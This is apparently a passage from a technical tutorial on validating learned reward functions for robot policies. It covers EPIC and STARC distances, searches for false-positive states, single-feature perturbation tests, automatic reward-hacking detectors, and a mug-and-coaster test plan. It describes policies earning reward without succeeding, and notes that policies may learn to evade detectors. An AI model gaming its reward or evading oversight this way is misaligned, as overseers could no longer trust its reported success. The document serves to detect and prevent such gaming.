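2. Convert each reward R to the form C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ], where the states S and S′ and the action A are independent random draws.
3. Compute the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over the coverage distribution.
4. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

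Step 2 removes shaping. If R contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the first term in the expectation contributes −γΦ(s′), the second contributes Φ(s), and the leftover constants cancel. Step 3 removes scale, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change a correlation. The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.71 for a correlation of 0, and 1 for a correlation of −1.

For example, suppose the reward is 1 whenever the mug is on the coaster after a step. We shape it with a potential of −2 when the mug is on the coaster and 0 when it is off, with γ = 1 and equal weight on all four transitions.

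| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Both after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays off | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Moves on | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Moves off | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Stays on | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The correlation between the original and shaped rewards is −0.45, so they look opposed. After step 2 they are identical, so the EPIC distance is 0.

In the maze experiment, the distances from the true reward, measured on transitions from a random policy, were 0.04 for direct labels, 0.07 for comparisons, 0.57 for state-only AIRL and 0.78 for AIRL with states and actions. A distance of 0.78 means that the learned reward was negatively correlated with the true one. Only the two rewards with small distances trained good policies.

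EPIC can also detect differences that retraining misses. Gleave and colleagues compare two gridworld rewards that have the same best policy when every move works as intended. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27 because their best routes differ when the agent might slip off a cliff.

For the rewards learned in the maze, changing the coverage distribution changed the distances by less than a factor of two and left the ranking the same. But if a distribution rarely includes some places, the distance can be small even when the reward is wrong there. To show this, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one false goal, where it is higher than at the real goal. The distance was only 0.02 with transitions from the random policy and below 0.0001 with transitions from an expert, because neither policy often went near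 the false goal. Mixing the two policies' behaviour raised the distance to 0.40. New policies trained on Mirage scored about −30, as badly as those trained on AIRL's rewards.

A small distance comes with a guarantee, but a loose one. Training on the learned reward R̂ instead of the true reward R costs at most

16K ‖R‖₂ D(R, R̂) / (1 − γ)

in true return. Here D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the reward, and K measures how much more often the best policies make a transition than the coverage distribution includes it. For a reward that is always 1 or −1, the bound is informative only if the distance is below 1/(8K). With ten states, four actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 400, which would require a distance below 0.0003.

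*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies another problem: step 2 combines states that may never follow each other, so it uses the learned reward's values on inputs unlike any in the data that reward was trained on. The paper proposes a distance that accounts for the real dynamics. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses comparisons based on a small sample of the possible transitions.

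Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also use the dynamics, and remove one more difference that doesn't affect behaviour. If an action leads to either of two states at random, moving some reward from one outcome to the other changes nothing as long as the average stays the same. STARC averages over the next state, removes shaping, rescales both rewards, and then measures the distance between them. One way to do the first two steps is

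C(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ],

where S′ is the next state and V is the value function of any fixed policy, such as one that acts at random.

The STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives an upper and a lower limit on the worst loss from using one reward in place of the other, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC provides neither limit, and its guarantee is proportional to the size of the reward, which shaping can inflate without changing how policies compare. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.86 for STARC and 0.78 for EPIC.

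Because STARC uses the environment's dynamics, a distance computed in the training environment can miss a reward's failure to transfer. For example, the unrestricted AIRL reward ideally equals the true reward plus shaping, averaged over the next state. Its STARC distance from the true reward is then zero in the training environment, even though it doesn't transfer to new dynamics. To detect this, we have to compute STARC with the new environment's transitions.

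Sample-based estimates of the distance between two rewards can also be far off. In a simulated arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite reward. This order is right, so such estimates can be used to rank several candidates, but they can't show that a single reward is correct.

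A large EPIC distance doesn't always mean that a learned reward is bad. VICE's log-probability is not a shaped version of a 0-or-1 success signal, so the EPIC distance between them can be large even if they lead to the same behaviour. In one of McKinney and colleagues' gridworlds, the distance grew with longer training, but new policies trained on the learned reward did no worse.

### Search for false positives

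Average accuracy is a poor measure of a goal classifier. Suppose a policy visits 100,000 states during training, of which 100 are real successes. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of the states makes 1,000 errors. If all of these are failures scored as successes, and the 100 real successes are scored correctly, 91% of the high scores are wrong. The misclassified states may show only a few distinct poses, but the policy can earn high reward without succeeding if it can reliably reach just one of them.

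The fourth check therefore uses the highest-scoring images instead of a random sample. We sort the recorded images by score, remove near-duplicates, and ask a person to label the top hundred. Several rejected images of the same kind, such as ones where the gripper covers the coaster, are a worse sign than the same number of unrelated errors, because they suggest something a policy could learn to repeat.

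Recorded images only show places that some policy has been. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, search more widely with a method called ReQueST. They first record random behaviour and use it to train a model p that generates trajectories. The method then searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

To find false positives, the search uses the total learned reward as J. The second term keeps the trajectory realistic, and λ sets how much realism matters. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward model trains on the new labels, and the search starts again. Other searches in the same loop look for low predicted reward, disagreement among several reward networks, or trajectories unlike any so far. The active queries in VICE-RAQ, however, cover only states that the robot has visited.

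In one experiment, the policy had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap in the opposite corner. It started near the goal during training and near the trap in the final test. Rewards trained on real trajectories did not penalise the trap and gave high scores for continuing past the goal towards it. The resulting policies failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward correctly classified every unsafe state, and its policy never entered the trap.

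Reddy and colleagues designed this test to favour unrestricted search, and set λ to 0. In a car-racing game with image inputs, however, the best results came from allowing only trajectories that were possible under the model. All the labels came from simulated users with access to the true reward, whereas a real person may not be able to judge a blurry generated image. The search also can't find false positives that the model can't generate.

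If we use the new labels to improve the reward, they become training data, so a fair test of the improved reward needs a new search.

### Change one thing at a time

A reward can give the right scores for the wrong reason, as in the earlier examples of discriminators that relied on shortcuts. The fifth check is to change only one feature of the scene and see whether the score changes when it should. Moving the mug off the coaster should lower the score. Changing the background, the lighting or the camera angle should have little effect.

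In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used two kinds of heat map to decide which features to test. One showed how sensitive the reward was to each pixel, and the other showed how much the reward changed when they blurred each region. They then tested their guesses with hand-made inputs.

In a simple gridworld, the true reward is 1 when the agent moves onto a goal square and covers it. The learned reward matched this on ordinary transitions, but the heat map suggested that it mostly ignored the image from before the move, the one that shows where the goal was. The researchers guessed that the learned reward depended on whether a goal was visible afterwards. When they deleted the goal from the image, the reward was close to 1. When they added a second goal, reaching one of them gave a reward close to 0.

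A reward for the mug task could have the same flaw if it is high whenever the coaster is hidden. The arm could then get a high reward by holding its gripper over the coaster.

A reward network trained on the Atari game Seaquest relied on the score display. One trained on Breakout tracked the ball instead, because Breakout's display updates one step too late to be useful. Both networks learned from the true reward, which should be easier than learning from demonstrations.

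But a changed score doesn't always mean a worse policy. A policy trained on the learned gridworld reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even with two goals in the environment. Removing the score display from Seaquest made the learned reward much noisier, but a new policy trained on it still averaged 540 points, compared with 934 for the true reward. Michaud and colleagues conclude that these methods reveal many differences that don't affect behaviour, and warn that the methods may also miss real problems. When a change looks worrying, the first check, training a new policy with the change in place, can settle whether it matters.

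Testing a reward under changed dynamics always requires retraining a policy on it, because a slippery table looks the same in images, and images are the reward's only input. The AIRL transfer tests retrained policies after moving a wall or disabling legs. Changing one feature at a time misses errors that occur only when two features change together, such as when the light is dim and the mug is white.

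### Automatic detectors

Judging thousands of episodes by hand is slow, so Shihab, Akter and Sharma built software to detect reward hacking. They combined six detectors and tested them on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from games, simulated robots and other environments. The experts found hacking in 21.3% of the episodes. The detectors caught 81.7% of these, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

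In 1,000 such episodes, the detectors would catch 174 of 213 hacking cases and raise 48 false alarms. If only 1% of episodes involved hacking, the same error rates would mean 8 of 10 cases caught and about 60 false alarms, so only 12% of the alarms would be correct. In the original test, a stricter threshold raised the share of correct alarms to 85–90% but cut the share of cases caught to 65–70%.

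The larger problem for learned rewards is that two of the most important detectors compare the training reward with the true objective, so they can't be used when nobody can write that objective down. The others flag unusual sequences of actions or sudden jumps in reward, which can also occur when a policy has found a good new solution.

The comparison with other software is less reliable. The paper says that one rival detector was trained on 2,156 "non-hacking" episodes, but 2,156 is the total number of labelled episodes, including those with hacking. Shihab and colleagues expect worse results outside simulation, partly because policies may learn to avoid detection. Automatic detectors are therefore more useful for choosing which videos a person should watch than for approving a reward.

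### A test plan for the mug and coaster

Suppose VICE has produced a reward for pushing a mug onto a coaster that depends only on the camera image. Before testing, we write down what counts as success: the mug is upright and fully on the coaster, the gripper has moved away, and nothing changes for five seconds. A person judges success from a second camera that neither the policy nor the reward uses. A marker on the mug lets software track its position through that camera.

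1. **Retrain.** Freeze the reward and train three new policies from random weights, for twice as long as planned. The mug task took about 1.5 hours in the VICE-RAQ experiments, so this would take about nine hours. Train a fourth policy on the tracked distance between mug and coaster as a control. Give each final policy 30 trials. Even 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true success rate of about 90%.

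2. **Plot.** Every 15 minutes of training, run ten trials and record the learned reward, the number of successes, and the number of each kind of failure, such as a tipped mug or a gripper left over the coaster. If the reward rises between two points while successes fall, watch the highest-scoring failures from that period.

3. **Compare.** Use the negative of the tracked distance as a reference reward. When both rewards depend only on the state, step 2 of EPIC reduces to γ times the next state's reward minus the average reward. We therefore only need to correlate the two scores across a varied set of images. If the correlation is low, look at the images where the two disagree most.

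4. **Search.** Collect images from all the training runs, from random arm movements and from deliberate attempts to fool the reward. Label the 100 highest-scoring distinct images. If all of them are real successes, up to about 3% of similar images could still be false positives.

5. **Change the scene.** Photograph each of the changes below several times, with the arm and mug in different positions.

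| Change | What the score should do |
|---|---|
| Move the mug 5 cm off the coaster | Fall |
| Hide the empty coaster behind the gripper | Stay low |
| Park the arm at the side, with the mug off the coaster | Stay low |
| Turn on a lamp, or remove a jacket from the background | Stay about the same |
| Move the camera 1 cm | Stay about the same |
| Use a different mug | Stay about the same, if any mug will do |
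| Put a slippery mat under the mug | Retrain a policy and judge its success |

If the gripper over the empty coaster gets a high score, we add images of it as failures and retrain the reward. We then have to repeat all five checks on the new reward with new images, because fixing one false positive can create another.
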